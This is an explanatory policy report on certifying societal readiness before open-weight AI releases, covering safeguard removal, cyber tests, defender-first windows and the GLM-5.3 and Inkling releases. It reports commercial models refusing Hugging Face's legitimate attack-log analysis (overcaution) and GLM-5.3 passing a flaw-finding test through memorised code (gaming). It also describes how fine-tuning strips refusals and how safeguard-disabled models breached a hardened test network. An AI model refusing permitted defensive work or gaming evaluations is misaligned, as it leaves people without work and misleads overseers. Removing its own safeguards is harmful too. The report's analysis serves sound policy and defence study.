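# Who could certify that society is ready before a capable open-weight AI model is released?

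## What would a certificate of societal readiness say?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies in China, the United States and France publish such models. On common benchmarks, the best of them are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's servers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Much of what makes open-weight models useful also helps attackers. Engineers can use a model that finds software flaws to repair them, but criminals can use it to break in. The same overlap exists in biology.

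Some researchers and developers have therefore argued that a decision to publish should depend partly on how well society could cope with the misuse. Applying that idea strictly would require a readiness certificate, which nobody issues today. The certificate would be a dated, reasoned finding by a named body that defences in a stated territory are good enough for a stated capability. The certifier is the body that issues the certificate and answers for it. Candidates range from government AI institutes to insurers, and their fitness depends on what the certificate has to contain.

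### Why nobody can take open weights back

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to an input. Training is expensive, but copying the weights costs almost nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the term "open-source" because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. The weights alone are enough for misuse, since anyone who has them can run the model and change it.

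A developer that serves a model from its own machines can tighten the safety filters, watch for abuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the developer loses all of these controls once the weights are public. Licences do little to replace them. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

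Safeguards trained into a model are released with its weights, but they are easy to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reviews the evidence. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data holds up better, because nobody can reactivate what the model never learned, but an attacker can still supply the missing information through a search tool. Attackers don't all need the skill to do this themselves, since one competent team can remove the safeguards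 and publish the altered model for everyone else.

Removable safeguards still have some value. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical comparison of release policies, assumes that sophisticated attackers remove them but casual ones may not bother. The remaining protection against determined attackers comes from outside the model, from the people who patch software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or restore a hospital's records. Bengio and colleagues drew that conclusion in 2026 when they made societal resilience the fourth pillar of their research agenda, beside risk assessment, development and control.

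### What readiness consists of

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Safety work on models acts on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three, reducing the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

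Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose terrorists use AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance through international agreements on prosecution and better detection of intruders. Defence keeps the attempt from succeeding, through measures such as patching and sharing threat information. Remedy limits the harm if the attack succeeds, with backup power for hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid, and compensation. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay on the same framework, uses cars as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, after seatbelts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving.

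Societal readiness here means how well such defences can absorb the harm that a given release would add. Bernardi and colleagues instead discuss resilience, by which they mean a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring whether they work. A country with excellent agencies may still be unready on the day of a release because they have not started work. Readiness may also fade if a country lacks the means to maintain it. A certifier would have to judge the present state of defences, and would need to know about the capacity to adapt in order to guess how long that judgment will hold.

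In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that defenders have a limited time to prepare between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls fast, so a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Keeping a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, out of everyone's hands would therefore mean watching more and more people, with less and less success. Toner proposes treating the time before wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders know what attackers will soon have. Developers can lengthen it by holding back open equivalents for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous capability earlier, so that work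 on defences starts sooner.

Toner concedes that the buffer may prove too short, and recent figures support that worry. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Commey, who cites these figures, warns that they measure the gap between release dates in one field, and that an attacker may need more or less time to get a usable substitute. A buffer also gives defenders time without requiring anyone to check whether they have used it. A defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the public does, has the same weakness if it ends on a fixed date, whereas certification would end it only when a condition is met.

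### The same model on either side of the line

Tse and colleagues come closest to writing that condition down. They judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment (E):** where and under what rules people run the model. With open weights this means any sector and any jurisdiction.
- **Threat source (T):** who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and note that an open release reaches all four at once.
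- **Enabling capability (C):** what the model makes possible. For open weights the test is what a well-resourced actor could extract through further training, which may exceed what the published version does.
- **Societal resilience (R):** how far a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Their examples include public training in spotting misinformation, stronger cybersecurity infrastructure and mandatory checks on DNA orders.

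E, T and C together determine the exposure, and R determines how much exposure a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when exposure exceeds that amount. The same model can therefore be acceptable in a country where every DNA supplier screens its orders but not in one where none does, and a model that is unacceptable this year can be acceptable next year. Tse and colleagues also recommend lower capability limits for open models than for closed ones, because E and T are both wider for open models. They sort models into a green zone (publish), a yellow zone (staged or restricted access, similar to what Z.AI did with GLM-5.3) and a red zone (suspend release).

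They attach no units to any of the four and ask for a "holistic judgment" instead of separate tests, which leaves much to the judge's discretion. They acknowledge that an open release can itself raise R by giving defenders the model, so that exposure and absorption change together, but a single overall judgment hides this.

Tse and colleagues do not say who should judge R. In their governance chapter, they give work to developers' internal committees, firms that adapt or host models, and outside auditors, but they ask none of these groups to assess how well a country's hospitals patch their systems. Their triggers for repeating a test are changes in training data, training methods, architecture, tool use or mode of release, which all concern the model or how the developer offers it. A collapse in a country's screening programme would not trigger a repeat test, although developers should periodically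 review whether the general growth of capabilities has moved the threshold. The omission is explained by the document being a guide for developers, but a developer cannot apply the threshold without some value for R and in practice will have to assume one.

### Four judgments that are easy to confuse

Declaring society ready differs from three other judgments that bear on a release.

| Judgment | Question | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
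|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a model | What can the model do, including after hostile modification? | Capability tests, expert attacks, trials of how much it helps novices | Whether anyone's defences would hold |
| Auditing a company | Did the developer follow its own rules and the law? | Records, interviews, access to weights and internal tests | Whether the rules are adequate |
| Certifying readiness | Can the defences of a territory absorb the added harm? | Patching rates, screening coverage, drills, response times | Whether the release is worth its risks |
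| Authorising a release | May the developer publish? | All of the above, plus benefits and alternatives | Nothing, if the authority has legal power to decide |

Model evaluation is the most developed of the four, but it is not a substitute for the others. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of readiness, and a worrying one does not rule readiness out, because a well-defended society might withstand a dangerous model.

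Authorisation involves considerations that a certifier should not weigh. Commey shows that if capable adversaries find substitutes (a rival's model, stolen weights) faster than ordinary defenders do, withholding a model can leave the defenders further behind. An authority might then reasonably permit release into a society that is not ready. It might also refuse release into a ready one because it gives heavy weight to irreversible losses. If one body both certifies readiness and authorises release, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether "ready" means that the defences work or that the benefits looked large.

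### What the certifier would have to put in writing

The first entry is the **capability**, described as a task, a type of user and a level of success. Naming the model is not enough, because rival models with the same ability will soon exist and altered versions of the named model may do more. The certifier also has to describe the marginal risk, which is the harm this release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. If a comparable open model is already in circulation, a new one adds little, so a certifier could truthfully report that defences can absorb the added risk even while they are failing against the older model. The certificate should therefore report separately whether defences can absorb the added risk and whether they are working against the risk that already exists.

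Release also adds more for some groups than for others. In Commey's model each group finds a substitute at a constant yearly rate λ, so the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λt). The group's gain from release is that fraction of the model's full usefulness to it. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, the gain at one year is about 39 per cent of full usefulness for the adversaries and 50 per cent for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who would hardly have found a substitute, gain nearly all of it. Nobody has measured these rates, but the calculation shows why a single figure for added risk would hide how much each group gains.

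A certificate would also need to state the **territory** it covers. Weights published in one country are available in every country, but a national body can vouch only for defences it can inspect. A certificate for France would give no assurance about Kenya's defences.

The certificate would have to state **defences and their measured coverage**, because the existence of a programme is too weak a test. Commey suggests milestones for a release that serves defenders first: tested patches, protected assets, open-source components covered, and support for organisations that could not manage alone. Each would need a denominator, a date and a method of measurement. Coverage also depends on neighbouring systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly quickly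 but flights stayed delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

The certificate should give **residual risk**, the risk that remains after all that, as a range. Tse and colleagues expect wider uncertainty for open weights than for hosted models because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last. They add that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, even if each is acceptable by itself, so the certifier would have to include earlier releases in the starting point.

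An **expiry date** on the certificate is useful even though nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. It stops a developer from relying on an old assessment before release and requires someone to reassess society's readiness afterwards. If readiness has declined, the response has to be more patching, screening or emergency capacity.

Some **events should reopen the finding** before it expires. Commey lists new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, observed removal of safeguards, and failure to deploy promised protections. Costs can change quickly. UK AISI's estimates for one long cyber exercise, at advertised prices, ranged from about $85 on a closed model to $1.19 on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A certifier should add to Commey's list a measured fall in the coverage of the defences.

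The following specimen is invented, as are the country, the certifier and every number in it.

| Entry | Invented specimen |
|---|---|
| Certifier and date | National Readiness Board of Country A, 1 March 2027 |
| Capability | A person without security training turns a newly published flaw in remote-access equipment into a working attack within 24 hours, using a model stripped of its safeguards |
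| Added by the release | Success on 70 of 100 test flaws, against 20 of 100 for the best open model already available |
| Territory | Country A only |
| Defences and coverage | 91% of 1,200 registered hospital, power and water operators patch within 24 hours (external scans, February 2027). 38 of 50 sampled operators restored their systems from offline backups in a drill |
| Finding | Readiness is sufficient for registered operators. The Board makes no finding for town halls, small firms or households |
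| Residual risk | 5 to 40 additional serious intrusions a year among registered operators |
| Expiry | 1 September 2027 |
| Reopening events | A stronger open model appears; the cost of an attempt halves; patching coverage falls below 85%; the government misses its June deadline for helping the remaining operators |

A headline saying "Country A is ready" would be false, because the Board left out most of the organisations that such attacks would reach. Some entries are also much harder to establish than others. A competent agency could obtain the patching and backup figures with scans and drills. To get from those figures to a range of 5 to 40 intrusions, the Board would need to know how much harm each defence prevents when attackers use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence on that question.

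## What would a certifier have to measure, and what expertise would that take?

Estimating harm prevented from coverage figures is hard, partly because different organisations hold the evidence. AI safety institutes test models and publish results. Hospitals, banks, DNA suppliers and software vendors hold the figures on defences, which they collect for their own purposes. A certifier would need both sets of evidence for the same kind of attack.

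The table covers four domains in which a capable open-weight release could do harm. Its indicators are illustrative, because nobody has yet had to settle a list. The cyber and infrastructure rows draw on advice that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave in December 2026, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The check on DNA orders is an example from Tse and colleagues.

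| Domain | Attack the model would ease | Defence that matters | Indicator | Who holds the data | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Finding a software flaw and turning it into a break-in | Fast patching; detecting and expelling intruders | Share of internet-facing systems patched within 24 hours of a fix; share of staged intrusions that defenders catch | Software vendors, scanning firms, network operators, national cyber agencies | Penetration testers, incident responders |
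| Biology | Planning and troubleshooting work with a dangerous pathogen | Screening of DNA orders; early detection of outbreaks | Share of disguised test orders that suppliers refuse; days from first case to alarm | DNA suppliers, laboratories, health agencies | Virologists, bioinformaticians, epidemiologists |
| Fraud and impersonation | Cloned voices, fake video and tailored messages in bulk | Checks through a second channel; payment delays | Share of staged impersonation calls that staff refuse; share of fraudulent payments that banks stop or recover | Banks, telephone companies, police | Fraud investigators, payment analysts, survey statisticians |
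| Critical infrastructure | Intrusions that stop power, water, hospitals or public payments | Isolating affected systems; tested backups; removing legacy equipment | Hours to restore service in a drill; number of connected systems that operators cannot patch or monitor | Operators, sector regulators | Control-system engineers, continuity planners |

Several indicators rely on staged attacks because records of real attacks are hard to interpret. Reported fraud losses can fall because banks have improved, criminals have moved to another country, or victims have stopped reporting. In a staged test, the certifier knows how many attempts there were and how many failed.

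### What the recent figures cover

Haigh wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". External scans can show how many machines meet that standard, but a count of the flaws defenders have found cannot. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic's later account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That figure covers only discovery, and a flaw remains dangerous until somebody has written a fix, tested it and installed it on the machines at risk. Commey notes that the White House also gave no repair times when it announced Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse for AI-assisted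 findings.

Detecting intruders is harder to measure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network, which the UK institute built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke through in every run they completed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes and costing about $50.

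The network ran automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team to respond to an intrusion. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from real conditions, including a missing Windows protection and a misconfigured router that gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Haigh warned that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A certifier could therefore conclude that hardened machines may not stop an intruder by themselves, but would not know whether an alert security team would catch one. Finding out would require repeating the exercise against active defenders, with experienced people on both sides.

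The biology figures also measure what models can do. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments, and they exceed AISI's expert baseline on open-ended questions by up to 60 per cent. Open-weight models were already close behind in August 2025. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release that month, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk.

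A high score on such questions does not prove that a novice could do the lab work, and it has no bearing on whether a DNA supplier would refuse the order. To test suppliers, authorised testers would have to order dangerous sequences, disguised as a criminal might disguise them. A virologist can judge whether a sequence was dangerous, and a bioinformatician can judge whether the screening software should have caught it. Epidemiologists would have to assess whether the health system would notice an outbreak in time.

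Tse and colleagues describe how an open release could weaken defences against fraud, but they give no rates. A company that hosts a model can watermark its output, but anyone who runs open weights can omit or remove the watermark. Defences that depend on spotting AI-made material therefore weaken after an open release, while a rule that staff must call back on a known number works however good the fake is. A certifier could test the rule with staged calls if employers agreed. Households are harder to reach, and surveying them takes statisticians who can estimate how many victims never report the fraud.

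Real failures give a certifier some evidence of how quickly infrastructure could recover. Engadget reports that some online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government and the European Commission, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A certifier can infer little from one slow recovery about how long a waterworks would take. They would learn more from drills, but drills require engineers who know the equipment, because a scan that is harmless on an office network can shut down an old industrial controller.

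### Why the readings do not add up to one score

A single readiness score, which a government would probably prefer, can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one country scores 90 out of 100 for cyber, biology and infrastructure but 20 for fraud, while another scores 70 in all four. The first country ranks higher, with an average of 72.5 against 70, although it can hardly stop impersonation. Its excellent DNA screening would not protect a pensioner from a scammer who calls in her son's voice.

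The same percentage can also mean different things in different domains. If 95 per cent of hospitals have patched a flaw, attackers can still exploit it at the other 5 per cent, but most patients are safer. If 95 per cent of DNA suppliers screen their orders, a determined buyer needs only one that doesn't. A small gap can leave a large risk if attackers can find it and all use it. Judging whether they can takes knowledge of the domain, which a statistician couldn't get from the percentages alone.

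Adding up defences makes more sense along a single line of attack, where one defence can partly compensate for another. If patching stops 90 per cent of attempted intrusions and monitoring catches 80 per cent of the remainder, 2 per cent succeed. This assumes that the two defences fail independently. A model that can both discover an unknown flaw and disguise its movements would weaken both at once, so more than 2 per cent would succeed.

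Failures also cross from one domain to another. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in complex technology. Perrow argued that when parts depend closely on one another and there is little slack, failures interact in ways that nobody foresees. Jackson writes about accidents with AI systems, but attackers can exploit the same connections. An attacker might use a cloned voice to persuade a help desk to reset a password, and so get into a fully patched hospital network. The hospital might then be slow to report the first cases of an outbreak.

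A certifier could require a minimum in each domain, so that strength in one could not hide weakness in another. Those minimums would still not reveal the route through the help desk. Only an exercise spanning several domains would do that, so certification would need emergency planners as well as the specialists in the table.

### Would a defender-first window be long enough?

Coverage readings describe the state of defences on one day. Ending a defender-first window safely also depends on a race between defenders and attackers. Commey gives a formula for this race, in which selected defenders receive the model at the start and finish deploying protection at a random time, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at another random time, and the developer publishes the weights after a fixed period τ. The defenders get an exclusive head start only if their protection is working before the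 attackers have a substitute and the weights are public.

Commey gives defenders' deployment a constant yearly rate μ, just as attackers find substitutes at the constant rate λ. Both times are then exponential, with averages of 1/μ and 1/λ years. The chance that defenders finish in a short interval d*t* around time *t* is μe^(−μt) d*t*. Multiplying this by e^(−λt), the chance that attackers still lack a substitute, and integrating from 0 to τ gives Commey's Proposition 5:

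P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the defenders' chance of winning if the window never closed. The bracket is the chance that at least one side has finished by the release date.

| Length of window | Defenders average 6 months (μ = 2), attackers 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | Defenders average 4.8 months (μ = 2.5), attackers 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | Both average 6 months (μ = λ = 2) |
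|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 9% | 7% |
| Six months | 52% | 60% | 43% |
| No limit | 68% | 72% | 50% |

The values 2.5 and 0.95 are Commey's illustrative baseline, and 2 is a further illustration. Nobody has estimated any of them from data, but the pattern is informative. Over a fortnight, the result depends almost entirely on how fast defenders work, because attackers have had little time to act. Over a long window, the ratio of the two speeds sets a limit that the result cannot exceed, however many months are added. In Commey's example with slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), a full year gives an 11 per cent chance, and an endless window gives almost exactly the same.

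Commey's calculation leaves out several things that a certifier would have to consider. It leaves out protections that turn out not to work and leaks from the selected defenders, either of which would lower the real chance of success. It understates what the window achieves because it leaves out other defenders who find substitutes before the release. Casual attackers do not take part in the race. Protection that arrives after the release counts as a failure, even though it prevents some harm.

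Treating deployment as a single event is the most misleading simplification, because organisations finish at different times. Suppose ten hospitals each take six months on average to put a protection in place, and their deployment times are independent and exponentially distributed. After six months, each has a 63 per cent chance of being protected, but the chance that all ten are protected is about 1 per cent, even before accounting for attackers. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities observes that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A certifier would therefore want to measure the full distribution of deployment times, including those of the slowest organisations.

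The exponential assumption is also flawed because it gives an unfinished patch the same chance of being finished on the first day as on any later day. Real patches need testing, so even 7 per cent for a fortnight may be generous. Commey concedes that the assumption rules out common shocks. One such shock would be a rival publishing a strong open-weight model, which would give every attacker a substitute on the same day.

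### How quickly open-weight models catch up

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber. This lag is relevant to λ because a published model is one way for attackers to get a substitute.

In the first of its two kinds of test, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web attacks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short chunks of text) per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks suited technically trained people with little security experience, and eight normally required an expert with ten or more years in the field. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every difficulty level. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which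 was five months older.

AISI then tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is slightly less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier, so its lag on this test was longer than the headline range.

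AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer networks than short tasks. It could not tell whether a model had stalled for lack of hacking skill or for lack of long-term planning. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It drew no conclusions about other fields. Commey adds that the earlier lag of six to ten months comes from internal tests for which AISI has published no results by model, so outsiders cannot easily check how far the gap has narrowed.

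In later tests, the lag varied by skill. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average.

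Z.AI then released GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues judge it strong at building complete attacks, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in the comparison. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a combined index from the research organisation Epoch AI and places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026.

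There was no lag on one narrower task, finding flaws that the Israeli firm A Security had hidden in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat all five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security ran every model inside its own attack software, and another set-up might rank them differently. Still, the result fits Commey's point that a model can be an adequate substitute for finding flaws long before it is an adequate substitute for carrying out a whole intrusion. A certifier would need a separate λ for each capability named in the certificate.

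Specialists also have to read the transcripts behind the scores. The security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source code. Code memorised in training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Someone who saw only the success rate could mistake memorisation for skill at finding new flaws.

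Putting a six-month lag straight into Commey's formula would give the right-hand column of the table above, in which half the defenders lose the race however long the window lasts. Commey's warning about release dates applies here, since an attacker may steal a closed model early or need months to put a published one to use. AISI also declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April 2026, and its own expectations have since proved too cautious. It spent five months building Zero Energy and, Engadget reports, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

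### The six missing measurements

Commey lists six quantities that the calculation needs and that remain unmeasured:

1. **Attackers' delay.** The time that sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route, including theft.
2. **Defenders' delay.** The time and money that different defenders need to get a substitute they may lawfully use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, which puts a downloadable model out of a small hospital's reach.
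3. **Deployment times.** The spread of times from getting a model to having tested protection in place.
4. **New attackers.** The number of people whom only an easy public release would enable, and the harm to expect from them.
5. **The value of wider participation.** The extra defensive work that more users would produce, and the relative cost of turning a capability into attack or protection.
6. **Blocked defenders.** How often a provider's safeguards refuse legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive evidence can stay on the defender's own systems.

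The last of these became a practical problem in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. Commercial models refused the material because it contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey notes that this single case cannot show how often such refusals happen.

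Ordinary research could fill some of the gaps. Software vendors could publish deployment times, procurement staff could record what defenders pay, incident responders could log refusals, and economists could study what wider participation adds. Attackers' delay and the number of new attackers are harder to measure because attackers hide what they do. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time available. A shared description would at least let the people who test a model and the people who test DNA screening consider the same attacker. A certifier would depend heavily on intelligence services and police to learn how many such attackers exist and what they can already obtain. Much of that evidence would be secret, so outsiders would find a certificate's threat estimate harder to check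 than its patching rates.

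## Who decides today, and does any public body have the mandate?

Developers decide for themselves when to publish weights, and a few now cite the state of outside defences as a reason to wait. The best-documented case is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026.

### Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from further training. That training included practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that cyber capability developed faster than the company had expected. The table gives the cyber scores Z.ai published with the model.

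| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming known flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | not given | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: attacking hardened software | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks completed out of 869 on a "two-hour" budget | 29 | 105 | 36 | not given | 216 |

Most of the CyberGym and ExploitBench scores appear in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The ExploitGym row draws on *GLM-5.3*, a reading of the model card by the Italian technology firm noze, and on My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

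GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little, because Z.ai ran each of the 1,507 tasks only once. Chance alone moves a score on that many tasks by about one point, which is more than the model's lead over either closed rival. The ExploitBench result matters more, because GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score there, although it stayed over 20 points behind the closed models. The ExploitGym row needs care because, according to noze, Z.ai adjusted the time budget for each model's speed, so "two hours" is not clock time, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figure did not come from Z.ai's own measurements.

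Z.ai let paying customers use GLM-5.3 at once but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety evaluation and hardening. Only vetted security partners could use the sensitive exploit features, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. eWeek also quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying a release. Wagner is not an independent observer, because Concordia AI wrote its risk framework jointly with Z.ai.

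Sources differ on how long the delay lasted. Two weeks from the announcement would have ended around 28 August, but noze, which checked the model's Hugging Face page on 2 September, dates the weights to 25 August. By Commey's formula, losing those three days lowers the chance of an exclusive head start only from 7 per cent to 6 for defenders who average six months. Z.ai had announced how long the window would last but no condition for ending it, so the state of outside defences played no visible part in the decision.

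Z.ai did some work on those defences. It used its models, together with security teams in China, to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that it also alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights. At launch, only 53 of the findings were public, and My Big Plunge reports that thousands were still under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects. An embargo is sensible because it keeps attackers from reading about unfixed flaws, but once the weights were out, anyone could use GLM-5.3 to look for the same flaws.

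None of these accounts mentions a finding by Z.ai about outside defences. They do not report how many of the 2,436 flaws had a fix by 25 August, how many organisations had installed one, or whether any country could absorb attacks made with the model. Z.ai was aware of the issue, because it had listed societal resilience among the four dimensions of its framework with Concordia AI.

Under the GLM-5.3 licence, a company that sells access to hosted models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue, including its affiliates, must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Because of the revenue threshold, the clause applies to large cloud providers, which could watch for abuse anyway, but not to a criminal group running the model on its own machines. By 2 September, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of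 a smaller version with no such clause.

### Thinking Machines asks whether the ecosystem is ready

The US developer Thinking Machines has gone further in writing. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which accompanies its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, has a section headed "Is the ecosystem ready?" The company describes readiness as layers of defence, beginning with organisations that patch early or catch attacks in progress.

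It proposes to widen access in stages, so that defenders can learn from a model before attackers can download it:

1. Selected defenders get access through the company's servers, to find weaknesses and patch them.
2. Vetted defenders may train the model further, still on the company's servers, to build tools that detect and block attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers may study its internal workings.
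4. The public gets monitored access, which shows what kinds of misuse occur while the company can still cut users off.
5. The company publishes the weights.

Thinking Machines says the stages do not lead automatically to publication. Each step is supposed to depend on evidence about the model and the defences around it. A readiness certificate would depend on a similar condition, but here the company would be judging its own product. It also sells Tinker, a service for further training, which is the middle stage of this sequence. Staged release would suit its business even if it did little for safety, which is a reason to want someone else to check the evidence.

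Thinking Machines assessed whether Inkling's two models would add material risk to what existing open-weight models already pose, not whether society was ready for them. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions that comply with harmful requests to see what an attacker could get out of them. These versions performed about as well as existing open models on dangerous biological, chemical and cyber tasks. The company concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk, partly because defenders already face models at or above Inkling's level.

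That finding concerns marginal risk and includes no measurement of any defence. The company acknowledges that it has not worked out how to measure ecosystem readiness, what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should halt progress. It promises a more detailed framework.

### The US review leaves open-weight models out

A public body could take over the decision only if it had authority over open-weight models, examined society's defences, and could stop a release. As far as outsiders can tell, the main US programme meets none of these conditions.

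On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security risks of advanced AI, which set up a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most capable models for government review. Semafor reports that the government asks for models 30 days before release. On 4 August officials told companies at the White House that the review would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same, citing three people familiar with the policy. CNN's *Open vs. closed* adds that the exclusion holds "at least for now". All three reports of the exclusion rely on unnamed sources, and the White House has not published the review framework.

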